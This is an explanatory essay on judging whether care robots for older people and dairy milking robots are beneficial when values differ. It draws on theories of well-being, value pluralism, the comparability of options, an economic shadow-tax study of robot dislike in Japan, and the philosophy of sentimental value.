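# What counts as a beneficial robot when values differ: care robots for older people and robots on farms

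## What does it mean for a robot to be beneficial?

A beneficial robot makes the life of some person or group go better, all things considered. This requires more than technical performance, which is how well a robot does a specified task on stated measures such as speed, accuracy, injury rate or yield. Engineers can test technical performance in a laboratory, but whether a robot is beneficial depends on the people who live and work with it, what they value, and what makes a life go well, which philosophers have never agreed about. Care robots, which help look after older people, and farm robots, especially those that milk cows, illustrate the difference because they are used in work that many people value for its own sake.

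The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in a Japanese care home that tried out a lifting robot called Hug. Staff there lifted residents by hand between bed, wheelchair and toilet, and over 80% of the staff reported back pain. They still rejected the robot, though its promoters had expected them to welcome it. Wright told his fellow anthropologist Jason Danely, in *Relatives and Robots*, that they did so partly because they wanted to care with their own hands and partly because they thought it disrespectful to move an old person about "like a piece of luggage".

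On a conventional dairy farm, someone milks the cows in a parlour twice a day, handling each animal every time. A milking robot, or automatic milking system, milks each cow when she comes to it, without a person present. The farmer no longer has to be in the parlour at fixed hours, but also loses the routine of handling each cow. Holloway, Bear and Wilkinson, in *Robotic milking technologies and renegotiating situated ethical relationships on UK dairy farms* (2014), note that the machines reduce the need for contact between people and animals, while some people claim that the robots make cows healthier, raise productivity and give farmers a better way of life.

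Calling Hug better than lifting by hand could mean that the robot does the task better, that carers want it, or that it makes carers' lives better. Evidence for one of these claims is not by itself evidence for the others.

Hug is a plausible example of a robot that performed better but that staff did not want. Whether it did perform better depends on the measure. Because it takes the weight, it should put less strain on the lower back than lifting by hand. But it may well take more staff time, since Wright found that care robots created new work because someone had to clean, store, update and move them. Every claim about technical performance depends on a measure in this way, so whoever chooses the measure has a large say in the result.

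People can also want a machine that does a job worse than a person would. The same care home later adopted robot vacuum cleaners because they did a job that the carers disliked. Even if the robots missed corners that a person would clean, the carers could sensibly still want them. Likewise, a farmer who cannot find a careful worker might want a weeding robot that pulls up a few more onions than such a worker would.

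A robot can be beneficial even if its user doesn't want it or it performs worse than another robot. A carer might use a lifting robot only because her manager insists on it, grumble about it for twenty years, and retire with a sound back. The robot may well have made her life go better, though she never wanted it. For a resident who can still half stand, a machine that lifts her whole weight gets her to the chair sooner. A machine that makes her do some of the work is slower and clumsier, but it may benefit her more by keeping her legs strong enough to walk to lunch.

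A milking robot could work well and be what its owner wanted, yet still not benefit him. A farmer might buy one and find that it milks well, but that its alarms wake him at night. He might keep more cows than he likes to repay the loan, and discover that handling the cows was the part of farming he enjoyed.

A claim that a robot is beneficial also needs to specify who benefits, because the same robot can affect people and animals differently. With Hug, the carer works the controls, the resident is lifted, and the manager pays. The same lift might be good for the carer's back but bad for the resident's dignity. A milking robot affects the farmer, the cow, and perhaps a hired milker who no longer has a job.

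### What care robots and farm robots do

Care robots do roughly four kinds of work. Some lift people, such as a transfer aid that moves a person from a bed to a wheelchair. Some monitor people, such as a bed sensor that alerts staff when a resident gets up in the night. Some remind people to take their medicine or help them through rehabilitation exercises. Others keep people company, including Paro, a therapeutic robot shaped like a baby seal, and Pepper, a humanoid that entertains groups of residents. The word "robot" is used broadly here. The large Japanese project whose engineers Wright studied included monitoring devices and toilet aids as well as machines that talk.

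The simplest of these devices is the most widely used. According to Actu Alt Plus' *Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (2026), a French article that reports Japanese figures second-hand, 66.7% of residential care facilities in Japan use a bed sensor every day and 9.1% use a transfer aid, although the transfer aid is better subsidised. Public money has therefore not been enough to bring transfer aids into wide use. Carers may dislike the machines, but price, storage and narrow rooms could also explain the low use.

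A wider survey, sent to care providers across Fukuoka Prefecture in late 2025, found fewer robots. In the *介護ロボット・ＩＣＴの導入状況に関するアンケート調査結果*, which covers care robots and information technology, 18.6% of the 1,386 providers that replied had care robots, and another 8.9% had partly introduced them or were still installing them. The other 1,004 had none, though 198 of these were considering them. Only 16.9% of the providers surveyed replied, and those with robots may have been more likely to do so.

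Humanoid robots that do the physical work of care are still mostly in the laboratory. Giulia De Togni, who studies Japanese care robots at the University of Edinburgh, describes in Asia Times (2026) a humanoid lifting a mannequin from a bed. Its engineers had repeated the test hundreds of times, with mixed results. In many of the demonstrations she saw, engineers had cleared the floor and adjusted the lighting, and in some they controlled the robot partly or wholly by remote. She expects machines for lifting, mobility and routine monitoring to be the most widely accepted. Figures from Japanese homes support this for monitoring but, so far, not for lifting.

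The most visible examples of companion robots are in China. The Shenzhen Nursing Home introduced its first robots in 2019, and its machines recite poems, play Chinese chess and lead residents through tai chi, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in 2026. The praise in that report comes largely from the home's vice president and a manufacturer. An analyst at the market research firm IDC told the newspaper that large-scale use was still at a development stage. Care robots are even rarer in private homes. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association, registered 536 sales of robots for care at home in 2024, compared with about 20.1 million consumer robots of all kinds, nearly all of them for household chores (*Executive Summary World Robotics 2025*, 2025).

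Farm robots include machines that milk cows, remove weeds and pick fruit, as well as driverless tractors that pull ordinary implements across a field. In a milking robot, the cow walks into a stall, usually because there is feed in it, and a mechanical arm finds her teats and attaches the cups. A weeding robot uses cameras to tell crops from weeds. A picking robot has to find ripe fruit among leaves and detach it without bruising it. Milking robots have been in use the longest. Taija Kaarlenkaski, who did fieldwork on Finnish farms, dates their commercial use to the early 1990s, first in the Netherlands, and reports that nearly 27% of Finnish dairy farms had adopted them by 2021.

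Farm robots sell in far larger numbers than robots for care at home. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counted close to 19,500 farm robots in 2024, about 6% fewer than the year before, and attributes the fall mainly to cultivation and milking machines (*service robots see global growth boom*, 2025). *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (IFR, 2026) reports almost 250,000 professional service robots of all types for 2025, with transport, hospitality and cleaning as the largest uses. These figures give only a rough sense of scale, because the 2025 numbers cover a sample of 238 suppliers and the federation strongly discourages comparing one year's report with another's.

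### Three theories of well-being

Deciding whether Hug is good for a carer or a resident requires an idea of well-being, which is how well a life goes for the person living it. A life can be admirable or useful to others and still go badly for that person. The British philosopher Derek Parfit sorted theories of well-being into three groups in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and this classification has become standard.

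Hedonism holds that well-being consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, and that everything else matters only as a cause of these. "Pleasure" covers any enjoyable experience, from a warm bath to a good conversation. A hedonist would ask how the lifting robot affects the experiences of everyone concerned over years. These include how much the carer's back hurts at the end of a shift and how much it will hurt when she is sixty, whether the lift frightens the resident, and whether the two of them lose a moment of warmth that they used to enjoy. The hedonist needs no separate view on dignity, because humiliation counts as a pain if the resident feels it, and a resident who dozes through the transfer feels none.

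Critics argue that making people feel good is not enough to make a robot beneficial. In 1974 the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. He argued that people would have reason to refuse it, because they want to do things and not merely to feel as though they had done them. Companion robots raise a milder version of this worry. A resident may enjoy talking to the robot as much as she would enjoy talking to a friend, and her daughter may still think that she is missing something.

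Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what he or she wants. In the case of Hug, the carers presumably want backs that do not hurt, but they also want to care with their own hands. A desire theorist has to weigh these desires by how strong they are and how much of the person's life is organised around them. Many defenders of these theories also discount desires that rest on mistakes, and ask what the person would want if she knew the facts and thought clearly. If the carer who turned Hug down understood what another twenty years of lifting might do to her spine, and would refuse again, then on this theory the refusal may well be good for her.

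On this view, being wanted and being beneficial are nearly the same, but not quite, since someone can want a machine because a brochure misled them. The standard objection is that people want many things that have no bearing on their own lives. In Parfit's example, I meet a stranger who is seriously ill and hope that she recovers. We never meet again, and she recovers without my knowing. My desire has been fulfilled, but it is hard to see how my life has gone any better. The lifting case raises a similar problem. A carer wants the residents to keep their dignity, including on the days when she is at home. If they do, the gain seems to be theirs rather than hers.

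Objective list theories hold that some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy them or want them. Most lists include health, friendship, knowledge, achievement and freedom. A list theorist would ask which of these goods a robot adds to and which it reduces. Carers' health should improve, but they might use their skills less, since Wright saw talking to residents and building relationships with them give way to the manual work of moving robots about. For a resident, the relevant goods might be respect and human contact. Here the theory differs sharply from hedonism, because being handled like an object could be bad for her even if she did not mind.

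The obvious objection is that somebody has to decide what goes on the list, and it seems high-handed to tell a woman that something is good for her when she doesn't enjoy it and has never wanted it. Defenders answer that the other theories also have an awkward result, since they imply that nothing is wrong with a life of contented isolation if the person has stopped wanting company.

In practice, the theories often agree. A back injury hurts, hardly anybody wants one, and nearly every list of goods includes health, so under each theory the injury is a reason against lifting by hand. The theories disagree about touch, skill and respect, which are the reasons the Japanese carers gave.

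### Pluralism, monism, relativism and culture

Value monism is the view that all value comes down to one thing, such as pleasure or satisfied preference. A monist can in principle compare Hug with a pair of hands by adding up how much of that one thing each produces, though the amounts may be hard to measure. Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values that cannot be reduced to one. To a pluralist, a healthy back and a respectful touch are different kinds of good. Some pluralists also hold that certain values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure them.

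Relativism is the view that evaluative claims are true only relative to a culture or standpoint. When a carer in Japan says that lifting people by machine is disrespectful, a relativist may take that to be true by the standards of her workplace and false by those of a British hospital where staff routinely use hoists. A pluralist may instead think that health and respect matter in both places, and that staff in each place balance them differently, perhaps better in one than in the other.

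The two views are easy to confuse because both begin from the fact that people value different things. Monists can accept that fact too, as hedonists do when they recognise that some people enjoy opera and others enjoy sheepdog trials. The fact is an observation about people, whereas relativism is a thesis about what makes a judgement true.

Finally, culture means the habits, meanings and expectations that members of a group learn from one another, including expectations about who should look after older people and how. A country contains more than one culture, and dairy farmers or care workers may have something of a culture of their own. Members of the same culture can also disagree. Danely interviewed family carers in Japan and England and at first heard the same stories in both countries, but later saw different models of care behind them, compassion in Japan and charity in England. He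 presents these as tendencies, with carers of both kinds in each country. De Togni's Asia Times article describes similar differences within Japan, where some of the carers she met welcomed a machine for the heavy lifting and others feared that it would make care impersonal.

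## Can one robot be objectively better than another?

Even carers in one country disagree about lifting machines, but this does not show that "better" is only a matter of opinion. People who call one robot objectively better than another may mean any of three things, and disagreement casts serious doubt on only one of them.

### Three meanings of "objectively better"

People who call one robot objectively better than another may mean that it scores higher on a measured scale. If one machine moves a person from bed to chair in two minutes and another needs seven, anyone with a stopwatch can check that the first is quicker. Claims about technical performance are objective in this sense. But measuring speed doesn't settle whether faster is better, since a resident who enjoys talking to her carer in the morning may think the extra five minutes are the best part.

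Someone who calls one robot objectively better than another may instead mean that it is in fact better for a particular person. For example, the spectacles that let one woman read her newspaper give her neighbour a headache, so no pair is best for everybody. Which pair suits each woman is still a matter of fact, and the optician can get it wrong.

Imagine two care home residents, Joan and Mavis. Joan hates being handled by strangers and would be glad to get out of bed without their help. Mavis has no visitors, and the carer's arm around her back as she gets up is the only touch she gets all day. A robot that lifts residents without a carer could be good for Joan and bad for Mavis. What benefits each woman depends partly on what she values, but a manager who thinks the robot will be good for Mavis is mistaken.

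All three theories of well-being allow for this. For a hedonist, the same machine produces relief in one woman and loneliness in the other. For a list theorist, it may deprive Mavis of her one human relationship but take nothing from Joan, because Joan's friends visit on Sundays. Desire theories most directly link what is good for a person to what she wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) gives the example of a person who desires hot baths, doughnuts and knowledge, in an order that changes with the occasion. Her desires make these things good for her, but her nephew can still be wrong about what she desires when he buys her opera tickets.

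In the strongest sense, one robot is objectively better than another if it is better whatever anyone's attitudes. Someone who claims this about a robot that leaves the resident in control of her own movements thinks it would be better for her even if she, her family and her whole culture attached no importance to control. Objective list theorists often hold this kind of view and desire theorists deny it, though the two positions can be hard to distinguish. The philosopher James Griffin, who defended the view that well-being consists in the fulfilment of informed desires, saw that once only informed desires count, what makes something good for a person may turn out to be its own qualities rather than her desire for it.

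Most practical disputes about robots depend only on whether a robot would be good for particular people. A manager considering buying a lifting robot has to find out whether it would be good for her residents and carers. She can do that without deciding whether anything would be valuable if nobody cared about it.

### Berlin, Wong and Nussbaum

Isaiah Berlin, the British historian of ideas who did most to make value pluralism famous, defined it in opposition to monism. He used that word broadly, for the belief that every genuine question has one true answer, that there is a dependable way to find it, and that all the true answers fit together. Berlin thought this was false of values. Liberty can conflict with equality, and mercy with justice, even when nobody has misunderstood anything. In his view, no general rule always puts one value ahead of another, so health would not always take priority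 over respect.

Critics complained that this was relativism under another name. Berlin answered with an example about coffee, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* discusses. His relativist likes white coffee, cannot understand how anyone could prefer black, and thinks there is nothing more to discuss. A pluralist, by contrast, can understand people whose values differ from hers. This reply is weaker than it looks, because someone who regards the difference as pure taste can also easily imagine liking black coffee.

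A better test is whether you have any reason to care about what the other person values. A British nurse who uses hoists all day may still take the Japanese carers' objection seriously, because she also wants to treat her patients with respect. The coffee drinker has no similar reason to care about the other person's preference.

Berlin insisted that values were objective, but it is not entirely clear what he meant. He may have meant that they are facts about the people who hold them, so that liberty is an objective value for someone who would be miserable without it. Or he may have meant that human nature makes liberty good for human beings. The second reading gives more grounds for criticising other cultures. Berlin thought that human nature varies, but only within limits. He also held that the first public duty is to avoid extremes of suffering. On this view, a care home could not justify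 keeping its residents tied to their beds by appealing to local custom.

The American philosopher David Wong goes further towards relativism, with a position he calls pluralistic relativism. In *Natural Moralities* (2006) he argues that there is no single true morality, but that many moralities are false or inadequate. He thinks the main purposes of a morality are to let people cooperate and to help them lead worthwhile lives, and that human nature limits which moralities can achieve them. A morality that puts duties to family first might qualify, as might one that puts individual rights first. Wong also requires that a morality be justifiable to those who live under it without relying on falsehoods. Suppose a care home insists on lifting by hand and tells its carers that nobody who lifts properly ever gets hurt. Wong would have grounds to criticise that rule even if everyone there accepted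 it. If the carers knew the risk and still thought the rule fair, he could accept it while also accepting a different rule in another country.

Martha Nussbaum, another American philosopher, leaves less room for variation. She lists ten capabilities, which are things a person must be able to do or be in order to live with human dignity:

- life, bodily health and bodily integrity
- use of the senses, imagination and thought
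- emotional attachment
- practical reason, which includes planning one's own life
- affiliation with other people, including being treated with respect
- relations with animals and nature
- play
- control over one's environment

The list is pluralist because having plenty of one capability does not make up for lacking another. Nussbaum wants governments to secure a minimum of each, and designers can borrow that idea. Cultures may fill in the details differently, and people may choose not to use a capability. If Joan could have company but prefers to watch the snooker alone, she has lost nothing on the list, whereas Mavis has lost something if the robot replaced the only person she saw. A farmer whose milking robot has taken him away from his cows might also have a complaint, since the list includes relations with animals. Nussbaum intends the list as one that people with different religions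 and philosophies could accept for political purposes, so she need not claim that the capabilities would matter whatever anyone thought.

### The argument from cultural disagreement

Disagreement between cultures, for instance about lifting old people by machine, doesn't by itself show that such judgements are true only relative to a culture, although relativists often argue that it does. Doctors once disagreed about whether bacteria cause stomach ulcers, even while bacteria were causing them.

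The relativist can add that disagreements about value would remain even if everyone knew the facts and thought carefully. That may be true of some disagreements, but clear cases are hard to find. One carer may object to a hoist because she believes it frightens residents, and another may use it because she has seen that it doesn't. They disagree about whether the hoist frightens residents, which they could investigate. Other people share a value, such as respect, but express it differently. Where strangers rarely touch each other, a hoist might be the more respectful way to get someone out of bed.

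The philosopher J. L. Mackie gave a more careful version of the argument in *Ethics* (1977). He thought people's moral codes mostly reflect the way they already live, so they approve of monogamy because they live monogamously. Likewise, carers who have always lifted people by hand might come to see lifting by hand as more respectful. If habit explains their belief so well, there is less reason to think they have detected a value that exists independently of everyone's attitudes.

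This argument has some force against the boldest meaning of "objectively better", but it is not decisive, since people might also adopt a habit because they saw something good in it. It gives relativism little support. Mackie concluded that claims about objective values are false everywhere, not that they are true for some cultures and false for others. The relativist must also decide which group sets the standard. If each nation sets its own, Japanese carers who disagree with Japan's standard are wrong by definition. If each workplace sets its own, a team of twelve could make any treatment of residents respectful by getting used to it. Surveys are needed to establish how much countries differ over care robots, but even a large difference would not change the fact that the robot is good for Joan and bad for Mavis.

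### Two robots and four scores

A made-up example shows how much the comparison depends on the weight given to each dimension. Two robots help people out of bed. The Hoist lifts the whole body along a set path while the carer does something else. The Frame supports a person who steers it herself, with a carer beside her. Each robot gets a score out of ten on four dimensions. Higher is always better, so a high safety score means a low risk of injury.

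| | Hoist | Frame |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 9 | 4 |
| Safety | 8 | 6 |
| Human contact | 2 | 7 |
| The person's control | 3 | 8 |

To get a total score, someone has to decide how much each dimension matters and give it a weight. The weights add up to 1, and the total is the sum of each dimension's score multiplied by its weight.

| Weights | Speed | Safety | Contact | Control | Hoist total | Frame total |
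|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Equal | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5.5 | 6.25 |
| Mavis | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 4.7 | 6.6 |

Joan and Mavis accept every score in the first table, yet the Hoist wins for Joan and the Frame wins for Mavis. Equal weights favour the Frame, but choosing them is also a value judgement, because it treats a point of speed as mattering exactly as much as a point of human contact. The Hoist wins if speed and safety together get more than about 59% of the weight, split equally between them, with the rest split equally between contact and control.

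The scores also depend on the designer's choice of scale, which they don't show. Suppose the Hoist takes two minutes and the Frame seven, and the designer takes off one point for every minute after the first, so they score 9 and 4 for speed. If he took off one point for every five minutes instead, they would score 9.8 and 8.8. Joan's weights would then give the Hoist 7.04 and the Frame 7.44, so she would get the Frame instead of the Hoist, even though her weights and the robots were the same. A weight is meaningful only together with the scale it applies to, so asking residents to rate how much speed matters to them from one to ten is unclear unless the designer also tells them how many minutes each point of the speed score represents.

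One robot ranks at least as high as another under every set of weights only if it matches or beats the other on every dimension. If it falls even slightly short on one, anyone who cares only about that dimension will prefer the rival. A third machine that scored 9, 8, 7 and 8 would meet this standard, since it would match the better of the first two on each dimension. Such machines are rare in care, because a robot often gains speed by taking over things that the carer and the resident used to do.

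The American philosopher Ruth Chang, whose work appears in the same encyclopedia's discussion of pluralism, doubts, however, that improving one dimension while leaving the others unchanged always makes the whole better. More pleasure, for example, might leave a life unbalanced. With robots, one can usually reply that another score must have dropped. If a robot lifts someone faster but spoils the conversation, its score for contact falls. But even when no other score has changed, adding up the scores may miss how the dimensions fit together.

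### When neither robot is better

Adding up weighted scores also assumes that the weights exist. Suppose another resident, Arthur, tries both machines for a month and understands them well, but cannot say that either is better for him. To test whether they are equally good, the engineers make the Hoist one second faster. If the two machines had been exactly equal, the improved Hoist would now be better than the Frame. Arthur agrees that it is better than the old Hoist, but he still cannot say that it is better than the Frame, so the original machines were not equally good.

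Chang calls this the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out the best-known version, Joseph Raz's example of a person who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one. If these judgements are right, neither career is better and they are not equally good. Many philosophers have concluded that the careers are incomparable, meaning that no comparison between them holds. That is a stronger claim than saying that they are incommensurable, because things with no common scale might still be comparable. For example, one novel can be plainly better than another though nobody can say by how many units.

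One reply is that one machine really is better for Arthur, but he lacks the information to tell which. John Broome and others defend another reply, that "better" is vague in the way "bald" is. For some men, it is neither true nor false that they are bald, and it may be neither true nor false that the Hoist is better than the Frame. If so, a one-second improvement would not settle the matter.

In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) proposes that two things can compare in a fourth way besides better, worse or equal, which she calls "on a par". Her example is Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and their kinds of creativity are too different for them to be exactly equal, but they can still be compared.

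Chang argues for this through a series of small changes. In Arthur's case, the series would start with the Frame, and each version would be slightly slower than the one before, until the last took all morning. Arthur can certainly compare that last version with the Hoist, because it is much worse. Chang finds it implausible that a tiny change in a single respect could make two comparable things incomparable. If she is right, we can work back through the series and conclude that every version of the Frame is comparable with the Hoist, including the one Arthur tried. Since that one is neither better nor worse than the Hoist, nor equal to it, the two must be on a par.

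Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable". Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does. Similarly, many steps that each seem too small to matter could lead from comparable machines to incomparable ones. This is a serious objection, and the argument from small steps is probably the weakest part of Chang's case. Parity has some appeal without that argument, since people who hesitate between two good options rarely feel that the options can't be compared.

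On Chang's view, Arthur can justify choosing either machine if they are on a par, but if they are incomparable, no choice between them is objectively rational. The economist Amartya Sen requires only that the chosen option is not worse than any other, so Arthur could take either machine in both cases.

A home that may choose either robot can end up worse off if it keeps switching. It might replace its Hoist with a Frame, the Frame with a slightly slower Hoist, and that Hoist with a slightly shakier Frame, and each swap would look defensible. Staff and residents need time to get good at using a machine, which is a reason to stay with it. Chang adds that by committing to one of two options on a par, people can give themselves a new reason to stick with it.

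Arthur's case doesn't persuade monists, who point out that people trade such goods every day. A daughter chooses a care home half an hour further away because the staff are kinder, and a carer takes slightly lower pay for a job with less lifting. If people can make these trades, perhaps they are measuring everything by one thing, such as happiness.

The examples suggest that complete incomparability is uncommon, but they don't show that there is only one value. Bernard Williams called the assumption behind the monist's inference "utterly baseless", since people weigh beauty against cost without treating both as examples of some third thing. Pluralists add that the daughter can reasonably regret the long drive even when she has chosen well, which would be odd if she had only taken more of the same good. But monists can explain this regret too. In Thomas Hurka's example, someone chooses between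 giving five units of pleasure to one person and ten to another. Giving the ten is better, but it still makes sense to regret that the first person gets nothing.

So neither the trading nor the regret shows how many basic values there are. For someone choosing a robot, it matters more that different goods can often be compared, and that nobody has found a general rule for how much of one is worth giving up for another.

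### Dislike as a tax

Economists can measure both a machine's efficiency and people's dislike of it in money. Omori, Nagase and Usui (2026), in *Preferences for Domestic AI and Robots in Japan*, a working paper from Tohoku Gakuin University, take their method from Gary Becker's economics of discrimination. In Becker's model, an employer who dislikes a group of workers behaves as though they cost more than their wages. Omori and colleagues similarly suppose that a household that dislikes a robot behaves as though the robot cost more than its price, and they call the extra cost a shadow tax.

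The robot in their study helps to prepare meals. They chose cooking because the amount of work is fairly fixed and people can plan it, and they excluded childcare and elder care because those demands are often unpredictable. Their results therefore apply to care robots only by analogy.

In Omori and colleagues' model, a robot costs *P* for half an hour, and in that time it saves *M* half-hours of a person's own work. If nobody minded how dinner got made, each household would pick the option with the lowest *P*/*M*, the cost of saving half an hour. Omori and colleagues replace this with *P*(1 − *δ*)/*M*, where *δ* stands for how people feel about the option. It is zero if they don't care, positive if they like it and negative if they dislike it. If a robot costs 200 yen, a paid cook costs 500 and each saves half an hour, a household with a *δ* of −2 for the robot and zero for the cook behaves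 as though the robot cost 600 yen, and hires the cook.

To estimate *δ*, Omori and colleagues ran an online experiment in March 2022 with 4,951 married people in Japan. Each person read three imaginary situations and chose whether to use a robot, hire a person, ask their spouse for help or do all the cooking alone. The situations differed in prices, the time each option saved, wages, working hours, the age of the youngest child and whether the household was looking after an older relative. Half an hour of robot use cost between 50 and 4,500 yen and saved between 10 and 100 minutes.

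Being the cheapest way to save time raised the chance that someone would choose the robot by only about 15 percentage points. If people cared only about cost, they would choose the robot whenever it was cheapest and never otherwise. Omori and colleagues regard the small effect by itself as weak evidence of dislike, because a calculation that leaves out people's preferences will misestimate the effect of cost.

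They then estimated the preferences directly, and the results are very strange if read as prices. The median *δ* for the robot was about −55,000 among women and −1.95 million among men. Taken literally, the men's median means that the typical man would treat a 100-yen robot as though it cost about 195 million yen.

Much of this comes from how the model calculates 1 − *δ*. It divides a measure of how unattractive the robot is by a measure of how strongly people respond to cost, then takes the exponential. Men responded very weakly to cost. If they had responded twice as strongly and found the robot just as unattractive, the typical man's multiplier would have fallen from nearly two million to about 1,400. The huge figures may therefore partly reflect people who took little notice of imaginary prices, and they are poor evidence of how much anyone would really pay to avoid the robot.

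Respondents also disliked paid human help, which both men and women rated much lower than the robot. Omori and colleagues suggest several reasons why few Japanese households hire help, including privacy, guilt, high prices and, after the pandemic, fear of infection.

Omori and colleagues simulated a subsidy that pays two thirds of the robot's price. In the more expensive of their two scenarios, the robot costs about 185 yen per half hour and saves just under ten minutes of cooking, so saving a full half hour costs about 570 yen. That is already less than the value they assume for half an hour of the person's own time, which is 700 yen for women and 900 for men, and it is also cheaper than having the spouse or a paid cook do the work. Yet in the simulation only 22% of men and 25% of women use the robot without a subsidy. About 2% more use it with the subsidy, and roughly three quarters refuse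 it either way.

It seems safe to conclude that many people would turn down a cheap cooking robot that saved them time. The claim that subsidies would hardly help is less certain, because it depends on the same weak response to cost, and people may give more weight to a price when they have to pay it.

### What a price leaves out

The shadow tax is useful because it counts dislike against the robot, so nobody can call the robot better for a household just because it saves time cheaply. But two people can have the same *δ* for different reasons. One woman refuses the cooking robot because she thinks it will set fire to the kitchen. Another refuses because she likes to cook with her mother's knife. Good safety tests ought to reassure the first woman but would be irrelevant to the second. If the fear of fire is mistaken, the robot might well improve the first woman's life, but it might make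 the second woman's worse.

Omori and colleagues attribute the resistance to concerns about safety, reliability and privacy, and recommend work on those. They may be right, but they estimated how much people disliked the robot overall, not why. Making the robot safer would do little for people who dislike it because they enjoy cooking.

Putting a price on something can also misrepresent why someone refuses to give it up. Raz imagines a person who is indignant when offered a large sum to leave her spouse for a month. Mavis's niece might react similarly if a care company offered her money to stop visiting and let a companion robot take over. She probably wouldn't think the offer was too low, and doubling it might make things worse. Raz's explanation is that refusing to compare the value of companionship and money is part of being someone's companion. He doesn't say that companionship is worth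 more than money, because then anyone who chose the money would be acting against reason.

Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. That may be a problem for a general theory of value, but it is less of a problem here because the niece does take part in those conventions and would lose something if she stopped. If an economist enters her refusal as an enormous negative *δ*, that implies some sum would be fair compensation, which she denies.

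In Becker's model, which he first applied to discrimination, an employer's prejudice against a minority and a carer's wish to lift residents with her own hands can both appear as a cost above the market price. If the two costs were equal, a manager could not tell from the figures that one was a prejudice to overcome and the other might be a good reason not to use Hug, so he would have to ask the carer why she objects.

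## Why might someone reasonably refuse the better machine?

A carer who turns down a lifting robot may dislike something about it, such as the noise, which engineers can often fix. But she may also not want to lose what the robot would replace, and a quieter model would not address that. Similarly, a woman may like to cook with her mother's knife even though she could buy a sharper one cheaply and a cooking robot would spare her the chopping. She keeps the knife because it was her mother's, and philosophers call this kind of value sentimental.

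Sentimental value is common, and "sentimental" isn't meant as an insult here. Gaïa Vu Ngoc's *On Sentimental Value* (2025), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes research in which people named three items they would save from a burning house. Many chose money or a computer, but about a third of the answers were things like photographs, gifts and heirlooms.

### Intrinsic value and value for its own sake

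A thing's value is intrinsic if it comes from the thing's own features, such as a knife's sharp edge, and extrinsic if it comes from the thing's relations to something else, such as having belonged to someone's mother. An exact copy of the knife would have the same edge, but it would not have belonged to her.

Whether people value a thing as a means or for its own sake is a separate matter. A bus ticket is valuable as a means of getting into town, whereas most people think friendship is valuable for its own sake. Philosophers call this second kind of value final value.

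The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore treated these two distinctions as one. He held that anything valuable for its own sake must be valuable because of its intrinsic features alone. If he was right, the knife's history can make it valuable only as a means, perhaps to happy memories. In 1983 the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard pointed out that a thing might be valuable for its own sake partly because of its relations to other things. Her examples included a mink coat and a beautifully enamelled frying pan. People may value such a pan for its own sake, but only if it can be used for frying.

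In a 2003 article, *Sentimental Value*, Anthony Hatzimoysis argued that keepsakes are valuable for their own sake, but he was wary of Korsgaard's examples. He thought that if a pan's value depends on its usefulness, the same account would leave out broken combs and pebbles from the beach, which are useless but still dear to their owners. He also proposed the term "complete value" instead of "final value", because "final" suggested the ultimate point of an activity or a basic ingredient of well-being.

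Fletcher (2008) replied in *On Hatzimoysis on Sentimental Value* that both worries rest on a misreading. Korsgaard offered usefulness as one relation that can affect final value, and her view allows others, such as having been a present from a friend. Calling a thing's value "final" means only that the thing is not valuable merely as a means. Fletcher seems right on both points, but Hatzimoysis' second worry still matters for robots. If a keepsake is not a basic ingredient of well-being, replacing it does not automatically make its owner's life go worse. A desire theorist would count the loss because the owner wants to keep the knife, while a hedonist would count it only if the owner minded.

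Fletcher (2009), in *Sentimental Value*, proposes that a thing has sentimental value if it is valuable for its own sake because of certain facts about its history. It may have belonged to a relative, friend or lover, been a gift to or from one, or been used or acquired during a significant experience. Animals count as well as people. The value can outlast the feelings that created it, so a ring may keep its sentimental value long after a divorce. A purely commercial relationship can't create it, so a stapler doesn't gain sentimental value merely because the boss once used it. Fletcher admits that the definition does not explain why some gifts become precious and others are given away.

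### Are keepsakes just a source of pleasure?

Fletcher thinks that most people in the owner's position would refuse to exchange the knife for something that gave them slightly more pleasure, such as a better photograph of their mother, and that refusing would be reasonable. If the knife were only a means to pleasant memories, as a sceptic might say, its owner should gladly make the exchange. People might accept a good enough offer, but this shows only that other things matter too.

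He also appeals to regret, as the pluralists do. A woman who accepts the machine may reasonably be sorry to lose the knife. Monists explained the regret in Hurka's case by saying that one person went without so that another could have more. They can't say that here, because the same woman gives up the knife and gets the pleasure. They would have to treat her regret as a mistake or a habit.

Painful keepsakes are even harder for the sceptic to explain. A widower may keep his wife's coat in the hall even though he knows he would be less unhappy without it. The coat could still be a means to something other than pleasure. Vu Ngoc suggests that such objects help people understand who they are and what matters to them. But he probably wouldn't swap the coat for another object that did this better.

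Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, agrees that keepsakes are not mere means but denies that they have final value, which is value for their own sake. He starts with examples that philosophers often use against Moore, including the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. Shelly Kagan suggested that this pen has final value because of what it once did. Tucker replies that the pen was useful because it helped to free people, and that its usefulness mattered because their freedom mattered. So the pen gets its value from the value of something else, and final value can't be derived that way.

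Tucker makes the same argument against three accounts of final value. One defines it as value that does not derive from the value of anything else, another as what it is fitting to care about for its own sake, and the third as what contributes directly to the value of the world. He thinks philosophers wrongly assumed that whatever is not valuable as a means must be valuable as an end. A toaster can be good as a toaster, for example, which is neither kind of value. He concludes that the pen has sentimental value, which he describes roughly as the capacity to stir someone's feelings. A thing therefore has sentimental value for a particular person and may have none for her neighbour.

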